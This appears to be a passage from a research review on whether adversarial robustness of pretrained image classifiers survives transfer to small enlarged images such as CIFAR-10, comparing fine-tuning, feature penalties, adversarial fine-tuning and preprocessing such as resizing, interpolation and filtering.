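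After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, attacks still moved the features considerably. Even with probing followed by fine-tuning, the AS score was 9.8, compared with 2.7 for the frozen network on Intel Image. Robust accuracy nearly tripled while the score fell by only about a third, so the classes probably also moved further apart, or the remaining movement affected predictions less. With plain fine-tuning, the classifier made fewer errors under attack than with probing but was more confident in them, and the attack raised the average loss slightly more, by 4.39.

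The recovery is also modest in absolute terms. The best method kept 44.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, and it had 53.11% robust accuracy at the larger perturbation of 5/255.

### Why the CIFAR-100 network shows the reverse

The best method for the ImageNet network was among the worst for the CIFAR-100 network. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%, and fine-tuning after probing reduced it to 1.4%. Judging by the AS scores, this may be because the frozen CIFAR-100 features were already steady on the new images, so changing them could easily do harm. The frozen ImageNet features were so unsteady on small images that there was little robustness to lose.

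The different attack budgets complicate this explanation. Clean training may leave a network with some resistance to changes of 1/255 but almost none to changes of 8/255. Results on Intel Image support this suspicion. The ImageNet features were also steady there, and fine-tuning did them no harm at 1/255, but it cut the CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy from 56.8% to 7.5% at 8/255. Attacking the fine-tuned ImageNet network with a larger budget could reveal damage that the 1/255 attack misses.

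*Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, provides a small check without enlarging the images. It measures the smallest perturbation PGD needs to fool the network on each correctly classified image and reports the median. For a ResNet-34 moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the median was 0.029 (about 7/255) on the original task. Retraining only the last layer on clean images kept 62% of it. Retraining more of the network steadily lowered the median to almost zero, as the CIFAR-100 results of Nern and colleagues would suggest.

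Results differed for a network that Wünsch transferred from handwritten digits to a larger set of handwritten characters that includes letters. The median rose from 0.195 to 0.270 as the number of retrained layers increased from one to five, then fell to 0.070 with six. Some retraining on clean images can thus increase transferred robustness even when the image size stays the same.

These medians mean little by themselves because they leave out misclassified images. The ResNet-34 with only its last layer retrained had 19.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. A larger network appeared to keep all its robustness, but its clean accuracy was 10.5%.

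### What a recoverable loss says about its cause

The recovery shows that the new images are not fragile for every network of this kind, but distribution shift could still be the cause. Features learned from photographs may lose robustness on pictures of garments on black backgrounds, and fine-tuning may restore it by fitting the features to such pictures. Fine-tuning could also make the later layers rely less on the fine patterns that an attacker adds to enlarged images. In either case, the frozen features and the new images together cause the loss of robustness, and changing either can reduce it.

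A problem with the extra-pixel version of this account is that clean enlarged images contain no fine patterns within their blocks, so training on them does not directly teach the first layer's filters to ignore such patterns. Any protection would have to arise indirectly, in later layers. A simpler explanation for the recovery is that the features fit the new images better, although the experiment does not rule out indirect protection.

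Nern and colleagues got better results by probing before fine-tuning than by fine-tuning alone, which suggests that the source network still had some robustness worth keeping. Probing first usually changes the features less, as Kumar and colleagues found, and if the ImageNet features were useless on small images, changing them more should have helped more. The evidence is weak, though, because Nern and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved, and they fine-tuned for only five epochs after probing but for ten without it.

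Fine-tuning might recover the old robustness or create new robustness. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned all the weights of two ImageNet ResNet-18s on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. The L∞ budget was 0.5, probably in steps of 1/255, though the paper does not define the units. The network with ordinary ImageNet training had 1.34% robust accuracy, and the one with adversarial ImageNet training had 66.10%. Their clean accuracies were almost identical, at 95.54% and 95.78%.

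Clean fine-tuning therefore does not produce robustness from just any starting point. But Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images from scratch, and it had 57.33% robust accuracy. A robust source added less than nine points to that. At such small budgets, a network can apparently gain some robustness from the new images alone, provided that it does not start from fragile ImageNet features. (These figures may be generous. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the network trained from scratch fell to 18.61%.)

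Some of the robustness that Nern and colleagues measured after fine-tuning may therefore be new rather than transferred from the source model. Training a network of the same design from scratch on clean images at 256 × 256 pixels, then attacking it at 1/255, would show how much, but they do not report this test.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that the images matter. They fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet network on each of seven datasets, and the share of accuracy it lost under attack tended to be larger for datasets farther from ImageNet, as measured in the network's features. The largest losses were on CIFAR-10 and on a set of noisy pictures of single letters. Starting from a robust network raised accuracy under attack on all seven datasets, most of all on these two, from 1.34% to 66.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.90% to 99.31% on the letters. Distance from ImageNet predicted the loss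 well only when the source network was not robust.

Fine-tuning does not preserve every kind of robustness. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, by Yamada and Otani, studied blur, noise and other common corruptions rather than adversarial attacks. It tested two ResNet-50s trained to handle corrupted ImageNet photographs and found that this training no longer helped after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The two models lost 6.7% and 7.0% of their accuracy on corrupted images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 5.4%.

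### Penalties on changes to the features

To keep fine-tuning from erasing robustness, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the source network. They adapted this from a method called learning without forgetting. In the notation used above, training minimises

ℓ(W g(x), y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖₂

where g₀ is the frozen source representation, g is the one that changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero this is ordinary fine-tuning, and with a very large λ it is close to linear probing. They first trained only W for 10,000 steps and then trained all the weights for another 10,000.

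The penalty uses only clean images, so it is not obvious why it should protect against an attack. The triangle inequality shows what is involved:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g₀(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖ + ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖ + ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x + δ)‖

The left side is how far an attack moves the new features. The first term on the right is how far the same attack moves the source features, which is small if the source is robust on these images. The penalty keeps the second term small. Nothing directly controls the third term, the difference between the two networks on the perturbed image. It will be small if the networks agree near the clean images and not only on them, which is plausible but not guaranteed after a small change to the weights.

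It worked well for a robust CIFAR-100 network moved to CIFAR-10, which Shafahi and colleagues tested at 8/255.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen features | 72.05% | 17.70% |

At λ = 0.005, the network had seven points higher clean accuracy than the frozen network and was almost as robust. With the weakest penalty, it lost nearly all its robustness.

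Shafahi and colleagues did not try the penalty on a transfer from ImageNet to small images, and the inequality suggests that it would help less there. With AS scores of 15.7 and 53.2, the first term on the right of the inequality is already large for the network that Nern and colleagues used. A penalty that keeps the features close to the source model's would also preserve their instability.

Zhang and colleagues penalise the instability directly. For each new image, their method searches for the allowed perturbation that moves the features furthest and divides that movement by the size of the perturbation. This is close to the AS score per unit of budget, except that it sums the absolute changes in the features instead of taking their Euclidean length. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of this quantity. With the robust ImageNet ResNet-18 as the starting point, the method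 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.10% with plain fine-tuning to 88.63% and hardly changed clean accuracy.

An unstable representation can thus become much more stable on CIFAR-10 with little downside. However, the method searches for damaging perturbations, which makes it a form of adversarial training, so the gain does not come from ImageNet.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning updates the pretrained weights on perturbed versions of the new images. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* starts from a Swin Transformer, a network that processes image patches within small windows, adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. It resizes CIFAR images to fit the network but treats the resizing as part of the model, so the attacker can change only the original 32 × 32 pixels.

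The proposed method first freezes the representation and trains the linear layer on perturbed images. It then adversarially fine-tunes the whole network, starting with that trained layer instead of one with random weights. Kumar and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for probing before fine-tuning.

| Method, all with adversarial training at 8/255 | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
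|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer only | 37.30% | 26.6% | 25.46% | 18.4% |
| All weights, random linear layer | 59.12% | 54.9% | 35.62% | 31.8% |
| All weights, linear layer trained first | 60.85% | 56.3% | 37.38% | 32.7% |

The first row contrasts with the 16% at 1/255. Here too, the representation came from ImageNet and stayed frozen, and the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, but the classifier withstood attacks with a budget eight times as large on 37% of them. The source network and the training of the linear layer may both have helped. The placement of the attack may also have helped, since the attacker had no access to the pixels added by enlargement. The result therefore supports the second explanation about as well as the third.

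Training the linear layer first added less than two points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breed photographs, it raised robust accuracy under PGD from 24.79% to 45.57%. The frozen network with an adversarially trained linear layer had already reached 45.45% there, so updating the other weights added almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, updating them added more than 23 points. The robust ImageNet features worked for the dog photographs without much change, but had to change considerably for small images.

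The source network still mattered on CIFAR-10. With ordinary ImageNet features, adversarially training only the linear layer gave less than 5% robust accuracy. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* also tried ordinary CLIP encoders, which were trained on far more images, but they did no better than ordinary ImageNet networks and much worse than robust ones.

Which transfer method is more robust depends on the amount of new data. Shafahi and colleagues compared a frozen robust ImageNet network with adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 subsets of various sizes. With very few images per class, the frozen network had higher clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust but took about three times as much computation.

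### Newer networks and longer training

Most of these experiments used only one or two source networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, two forms of adversarial training, and three ways of adapting the networks to six new image datasets. Its ranking combines accuracy on clean images, under three kinds of adversarial attack, and under common corruptions.

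Adversarially pretrained networks took the first three places when only the linear layer was trained, and again when all the weights were trained for just five epochs. With 50 epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth, and first place went to a large convolutional network with ordinary pretraining on a bigger version of ImageNet. The best result after 50 epochs was also far better overall than the best result from training only the linear layer.

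A robust source thus matters most when the network can learn little from the new images, as in the linear probing of Nern and colleagues. However, none of the six collections, which include aircraft, flowers, pets and satellite views, consists of tiny images, so the study cannot show whether the same ranking would hold for images enlarged eightfold.

Shorter adversarial retraining can be worthwhile for small images at their native size. Wünsch retrained the last two blocks of a robust CIFAR-10 WideResNet on perturbed CIFAR-100 images, which took about a tenth as long as adversarially training a network from scratch. The retrained network had lower clean accuracy (47.8% versus 52.8%), but the median smallest perturbation needed to cause an error was larger (0.022 versus 0.018).

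### Robust CLIP encoders

Much recent work on transferred robustness concerns CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. It can therefore classify new images without a new linear layer, by comparing an image's features with those of short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". The text features replace the rows of W. If the image features are unsteady on small pictures, this method has no training stage that could correct them.

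Adversarial fine-tuning makes the image encoder steadier on average. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) measures how much random noise changes the encoder's features on images from 16 collections, and finds that adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduces the change. This is a milder test than the AS score, which is based on a search for the worst perturbation instead of a random one.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP adversarially while penalizing changes to its features and predictions, much as Shafahi and colleagues did for ResNets. The feature penalty markedly improved clean accuracy on new datasets. The resulting model averaged 54.27% accuracy on clean images from 14 datasets, compared with 62.03% for the original CLIP, so it still lost some of CLIP's general ability.

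*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) tests fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet and 14 other collections with 20 steps of PGD at 1/255, the same number of steps and budget that Nern and colleagues used for their ImageNet network. It summarises robustness mainly by averages over the collections, which can hide a collapse on one of them. For example, the frozen ImageNet network's robust accuracies of 16%, 0% and 85.3% average about 34%, which hides the 0% on Fashion-MNIST.

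## Whether preprocessing can restore the robustness

Fine-tuning restores some of the lost robustness by changing the network, while preprocessing changes only the images, for example by enlarging them less before they enter the network. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images less is a useful test of the competing explanations because it does not change their colours, subjects or classes. Robustness should rise as the enlargement shrinks if enlargement caused the collapse, but stay low at every input size if the colours, subjects or classes did.

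### Enlarging the images less

Nern and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 transfer with images enlarged to 128 × 128 and 64 × 64 pixels instead of 256 × 256. They kept the ImageNet network frozen and fitted a new linear layer for each size.

| Input size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept | Clean loss | Loss under attack | AS score | Images meeting the margin condition |
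|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 92% | 16% | 17% | 0.22 | 4.36 | 15.7 | 0.1% |
| 128 × 128 | 86% | 57% | 66% | 0.41 | 1.31 | 12.7 | 0.2% |
| 64 × 64 | 64% | 48% | 75% | 1.04 | 1.49 | 8.2 | 0.1% |

Going from 256 to 128 pixels more than tripled robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only six points. At 64 pixels, the network kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was so much lower that robust accuracy fell to 48%. The frozen network at 128 pixels was more robust than even the best fine-tuned network at 256 pixels, which had 44.5% robust accuracy but a much higher clean accuracy of 98.5%.

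CIFAR-10's subjects, colours and classes were the same at all three sizes, so they are not enough to make the frozen network lose its robustness. The result also shows that frozen ImageNet features can support a moderately robust CIFAR-10 classifier, even with a linear layer trained only on clean images.

The experiment is less helpful for determining how enlargement reduces robustness, because reducing the enlarged size changes two things at once. The attacker has fewer values to change for every original one, with 64 at 256 pixels, 16 at 128 pixels and only 4 at 64 pixels. The images also become less smooth at the scale of the network's filters. A first-layer filter 7 pixels wide spans less than one original pixel at the largest size, 1.75 at the middle size and 3.5 at the smallest. Either change would raise the share of accuracy kept.

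A comparison with Intel Image suggests that the number of extra values doesn't fully explain the loss of robustness. Intel Image photographs have 2.9 input values per original value at 256 pixels, not much less than the 4 for CIFAR-10 at 64 pixels. Yet the network kept 94% of its clean accuracy on Intel Image and 75% on the small CIFAR-10 inputs. Its AS score was 2.75 on Intel Image and 8.2 on CIFAR-10. Either some other property of CIFAR-10 pictures makes the network less robust, or small inputs do so by themselves.

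### Whether the attack became weaker

Nern and colleagues give an attack budget of 1/255 for the ImageNet network and mention no change for the smaller inputs, so the budget presumably stayed the same. If so, the attack's maximum L2 length fell from 1.74 at 256 pixels to 0.87 at 128 and 0.43 at 64, and part of the gain may come from this weaker attack.

It is hard to say how large that part is. Shrinking the input also brings the images closer together in L2, so the attack stayed about as strong relative to the distances between images. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks trained separately for each size could usually withstand larger changes per pixel value when the images were small. A fixed budget of 1/255 is therefore probably an easier test at 64 pixels than at 256, even for a network that suits both sizes.

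When Nern and colleagues doubled the attack budget against the CIFAR-100 network from 8/255 to 16/255, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 24 points. Halving the L2 length of an attack could plausibly have an effect of similar size, which would be more than half of the 41-point rise between 256 and 128 pixels. This is a rough guide because the network and the budgets were different.

Nern and colleagues do not report two controls that would show why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises at 128 pixels. The first would raise the budget to 2/255 at 128 pixels and 4/255 at 64, which keeps the L2 limit at 1.74. The second would feed Intel Image photographs to the network at the same three sizes. If robust accuracy on these photographs did not rise at 128 pixels, the rise for CIFAR-10 would have to come from undoing the enlargement rather than from an easier attack.

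### Does a shift remain at every size?

The AS score fell along with the input size, and it can be used to rank the three sizes correctly by the share of accuracy kept. But the changes in score aren't proportional to the changes in share. The score fell by only 19% from 256 to 128 pixels, while the share almost quadrupled, and by 35% from 128 to 64 pixels, while the share rose by just nine points. The peak in robust accuracy itself, at 128 pixels, also can't be seen from the score.

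The proportion of images that meet the margin condition hardly changed, even though the features move only about half as far under attack at 64 pixels. The winning class's much smaller lead at 64 pixels may explain this. The clean loss corresponds to a probability of about 80% for the correct class at 256 pixels but only about 35% at 64, so even the smaller movement could carry most images across a decision boundary.

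Nern and colleagues conclude that a tangible distribution shift remains at smaller sizes, because the score stays high. At 64 pixels it is still more than six times the network's score of 1.27 on ImageNet photographs. A problem clearly remains, but it may not be the same one as at 256 pixels. The ImageNet photographs were scored at their usual input size, so the comparison varies both the kind of image and the size of the input. ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 pixels would be a better baseline, and their score might be well above 1.27.

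They also write that the shift is evident however the images are scaled. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because it covers three sizes and apparently only one resizing method.

### Why small inputs cost clean accuracy

Clean accuracy probably fell from 92% to 64% because the network was trained on photographs at about 224 pixels and works less well at other sizes. Missing detail can't explain the drop, because each enlarged picture contains the same information as the original CIFAR-10 image, whether the network receives it at 256 pixels or at 64.

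*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways a different input size impairs an image network. The first is by changing the apparent size of objects. A dog that spans 150 pixels in a 224-pixel image spans about 43 in a 64-pixel one. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so they handle changes of position fairly well, but they have no comparable mechanism for scale and must learn each scale from examples.

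The other problem arises when a ResNet averages its features over all positions. There are 7 × 7 positions for a 224-pixel image but only 2 × 2 for a 64-pixel one, and a feature is much more likely to be absent from all four positions than from all 49. In an ordinary ResNet-50, Touvron and colleagues found that the share of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, while the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. The final layer therefore receives values unlike those it was trained on.

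They also measured what the mismatch costs on ImageNet and how much of it simple adjustments recover.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy at 64 pixels | Accuracy at 128 pixels | Accuracy at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 224 pixels, unchanged | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Trained at 224 pixels, final layer retrained at the new size | 40.6% | 67.3% | 77.1% |
| Trained at 224 pixels, final layer and last batch normalisation retrained | 41.7% | 67.7% | 77.1% |
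| Trained at the size of the test | 63.2% | 73.3% | 77.0% |

At 64 pixels, a network trained for that size beat the unadjusted one by 34 points. Retraining the final layer recovered only 11 of them. Linear probing makes the same kind of adjustment, so it probably leaves most of the mismatch inside the frozen layers. At 128 pixels, the gap was only about 8 points. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, with a loss of 6 points at 128 pixels and 28 at 64.

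These networks were neither adversarially trained nor attacked. The results still make the remaining AS score of 8.2 harder to interpret, because the network was never trained on 64-pixel inputs. Shrinking the input may have removed one source of instability and introduced another.

Newer models also struggle with low resolution. *LR0.FM* (2025) compares 66 zero-shot image classifiers and finds that their features for different images overlap at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. The benchmark measures accuracy without an attacker, but overlapping features leave smaller margins between classes, which would make an attack easier even if it moved the features no further than at higher resolution.

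### Shrinking photographs and enlarging them again

The opposite kind of preprocessing makes ordinary photographs resemble CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues used it to study why the best amount of adversarial pretraining varied so much between datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did best with networks trained against L2 budgets of 3 and 1, while most of the others did best with budgets about ten times smaller. To investigate, they shrank the images in twelve datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again to the size that ImageNet networks expect.

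The table shows clean accuracy on some of the collections with a frozen ResNet-50. The robust network was trained with an L2 budget of 3.

| Collection | Original images, ordinary network | Original images, robust network | Shrunk and enlarged, ordinary network | Shrunk and enlarged, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 88.95% | 87.43% | 56.55% | 78.86% |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 86.49% | 66.65% | 78.31% |
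| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 36.46% | 46.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 79.63% | 94.81% |

The ordinary network was more accurate than the robust one on nine of the twelve datasets with the original images, but the robust network was more accurate on all twelve when the images' resolution was reduced. The photographs still showed the same flowers and pets, so resolution explains most of why the CIFAR datasets had looked unusual.

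Salman and colleagues suggest that the reason is that enlarging images increases the L2 distance between them, so a network trained to ignore L2 changes of length 3 can still detect the differences that matter. In a collection of detailed photographs, the classes may differ in small details that such a network has learned to ignore. Salman and colleagues say the evidence supports this idea but does not prove it. Ordinary networks also rely more on fine texture and lose more accuracy when it disappears, which may be a simpler part of the explanation.

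Much of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy came from the mismatch, not from lost information. On Caltech-101, shrinking and then enlarging the images lowered the frozen network's accuracy by 32 points. When Salman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, accuracy fell by only 11 points, from 93.42% to 82.18%, although the images had lost the same detail.

All of these figures are clean accuracies, so they don't measure whether the procedure destroys robustness. Attacking processed images would help to settle this, and Intel Image is the obvious dataset to use because the frozen network that Nern and colleagues used had 85.3% robust accuracy on it. The test would shrink its photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarge them to 256 × 256, fit a new linear layer and attack at 1/255, leaving the scenes and their classes unchanged. A fall in robust accuracy to near 16% would show that low resolution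 followed by enlargement is enough to cause the collapse, while a small fall would suggest that other peculiarities of CIFAR-10 are responsible. The gain from smaller inputs makes a large fall seem more likely, but Salman and colleagues did not run this attack.

### Pretraining on shrunken ImageNet photographs

One can also shrink the pretraining images instead of enlarging the new ones. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The network could then take CIFAR images at their native resolution. They adapted it by further adversarial training and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

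| Training | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on CIFAR only | 45.8% | 24.3% |
| Shrunken ImageNet, then only the linear layer | 46.6% | 26.1% |
| Shrunken ImageNet, then all weights | 57.4% | 33.5% |

The classifier with a frozen representation from ImageNet was at least as robust as one adversarially trained from scratch on CIFAR images. The network that failed at 256 pixels was also pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so the difference in source between ImageNet and CIFAR is not enough to destroy robustness when the image sizes match.

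Subjects shared between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 explain little of the success. Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, including the many dog breeds, from the pretraining set and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. The pretraining had to include adversarial attacks; ordinary pretraining on the shrunken photographs gave little robustness.

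Robust accuracy also holds up reasonably well under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack used 100 steps instead of 20. An outside researcher who used 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts on a sample of 1,000 images reduced it to 52.9%.

Shrinking the pretraining images removes both the extra pixels and the unnatural smoothness, so it can't separate their effects any better than a smaller enlargement can. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* adversarially trained a linear layer on frozen ImageNet features and attacked the images before enlarging them. The resulting model's robust accuracy was 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 25.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 46.6% and 26.1% for the network trained on shrunken photographs. If smoothness alone ruined robust ImageNet features, the gap should probably have been larger, especially on CIFAR-100. But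 the networks and pretraining budgets also differed, so this is only weak evidence that the extra pixels are to blame.

Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial training at every stage, so their results overstate how much robustness the new classifier inherits. They do not report results for a linear layer trained on clean images, which could be compared directly with the 16% at 1/255. Their approach also requires adversarially training a new network instead of using the many that already exist for larger images.

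### The choice of interpolation method

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image by copying pixels creates a grid of sharp edges that real photographs do not contain. Bilinear interpolation smooths these edges. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) explains that bicubic interpolation calculates each new value from 16 neighbouring pixels instead of four. A smoother method could make the enlarged images more like photographs, or it could remove the last sharp edges that the network's filters respond to.

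If an attacker perturbs the image before it is resized, the perturbation is interpolated along with the picture, whereas interpolation affects only the underlying picture if the attack comes after resizing. If the attacker raises and lowers neighbouring original pixels by equal amounts in a chessboard pattern, enlarging the image by copying pixels preserves every change at full strength. Bilinear interpolation blends the opposite changes together, so that after an eightfold enlargement the root-mean-square change is only about a third as large. An attacker can avoid this weakening by using broader patterns, but these may do less harm.

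Some evidence suggests that robust networks are more sensitive to interpolation than ordinary ones. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies attacks designed on one network and used against another, with random resizing during the design. For attacks designed on an ordinary network, resizing with bilinear interpolation raised the success rate from 44.0% to 58.9%, and other methods changed the result by less than two points. For attacks designed on a robust network, resizing lowered the success rate by 10.4 points with bilinear interpolation and 5.1 with bicubic. The study attributes this to how strongly each method suppresses fine detail. However, it concerns how well attacks transfer between networks, and a robust classifier for enlarged CIFAR images might respond differently.

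*IRAD* (2023) uses resampling to defend a WideResNet-28-10. Bilinear resampling at displaced positions considerably raised robust accuracy and modestly lowered clean accuracy, while nearest-neighbour resampling made little difference. Bilinear resampling seems to weaken some of the perturbation by blurring it, whereas nearest-neighbour resampling copies pixels and so mostly moves it. These gains can shrink when the attacker knows about the resampling and calculates gradients through it, as Fort did when he attacked images before they were enlarged.

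None of these experiments compares interpolation methods for a frozen robust ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, so the effect of interpolation on transferred robustness is untested. *The Shape of Events* (2026) does not test this either. It follows a typical recipe for 19 image collections, resizing to 256 pixels with antialiasing, cropping to 224 and applying ImageNet's normalisation. Antialiasing smooths an image when it shrinks, so it should hardly affect enlarged CIFAR images. One of the study's five models is adversarially trained, but the study compares the models on clean accuracy.

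### Normalisation and contrast

Most image networks subtract a fixed mean from each colour channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation, both calculated on ImageNet. Replacing these with values from the new images is unlikely to help much with CIFAR-10. The standard deviations researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10 are only about 8% to 16% larger than ImageNet's. Dividing by them would shrink both the images and the perturbations by a similar percentage, while the AS score on CIFAR-10 is about twelve times the score on ImageNet.

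Normalizing with Fashion-MNIST's standard deviation of about 0.35, instead of ImageNet's 0.23, would shrink perturbations at the network's input by roughly a third. If the features responded in proportion, the AS score would fall from 53.2 to about 35, still far too high. The change would also reduce the contrast of the garments by the same proportion. Nern and colleagues did not test this remedy, but it looks unpromising based on these estimates.

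Stretching the contrast has a similar weakness. Suppose that a cat differs from its background by 20 brightness steps and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8. Doubling the contrast raises the difference to 40, but if the attack comes first, it also raises the perturbation to 16, so the ratio stays the same. Stretching improves the ratio only if the attacker must work on the stretched image with the original budget, and the gain then comes from an easier test, not a better classifier. Nonlinear changes, such as the saturation that Ding and colleagues applied before training, could behave differently, but their results do not show what saturation would do for a frozen network.

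### Re-estimating the batch statistics

Updating the averages in the batch-normalisation layers falls between preprocessing and fine-tuning, because it changes the network but not its trained weights. Salman and colleagues did this in their frozen networks but measured only clean accuracy.

Touvron and colleagues tried a related correction for changes in input size. They adjusted the mean and variance of each signal before the last nonlinear step to match the values at the training size. At 64 pixels, this raised accuracy from 29.4% to 29.8%. Combined with a retrained final layer, it gave 41.8%, compared with 40.6% for the retrained layer alone. They also tried a simple formula that matched the overall distribution of the averaged features almost perfectly, but it did not improve accuracy.

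Matching summary statistics thus does little to make the features useful again, at least in the last layers. Adjusting every layer might help more, but it might also amplify perturbations. A fair test would compare frozen and updated statistics in the same robust ImageNet network under the same attack, but none of these studies reports such a test.

### Filters in front of the network

A filter could isolate the effect of the extra pixels more cleanly than any change of size. It would replace every pixel in each 8 × 8 block of the enlarged image with the block's average. A clean CIFAR-10 image enlarged by copying pixels would pass through unchanged, so clean accuracy would stay at 92%. If an attacker altered the enlarged image, the filter would remove every pattern within the blocks. Because the network, the input size and the clean images would all stay the same, any rise in robust accuracy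 above 16% would measure the effect of the extra pixels alone. The filter would take very little compute, but Nern and colleagues do not report trying one.

In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train an auto-encoder to filter images before they reach a frozen network. An auto-encoder compresses an image into a list of features and reconstructs the image from them. Theirs learns to reconstruct clean images while keeping the compressed features of a perturbed image close to those of the clean one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they enlarge the images from 32 to 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation.

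They prove a limit similar to Lemma 1. For two feature vectors a and b of length 1, the distance between them depends only on the cosine of the angle between them:

‖a − b‖₂ = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b))

If an attack leaves the cosine at 0.98, the features move by √0.04, or 0.2. If the loss can rise by at most M per unit of movement, the attack raises it by at most 0.2M. Training the auto-encoder to keep the cosine high therefore limits how much an attack can raise the loss.

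Liu, Huang and colleagues also show why a good reconstruction does not guarantee robustness. They construct an example in which the auto-encoder reproduces clean images perfectly and restores attacked images almost perfectly, but the classifier behind it still fails under attack. The tiny remaining error can carry an image across a class boundary, so a filter cannot be judged only by how clean its output looks.

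They report that their auto-encoder improves robustness on new tasks. However, the networks that receive its output had only ordinary pretraining. The auto-encoder itself needs adversarial training on the new images, so any robustness it provides comes from that training and not from ImageNet.
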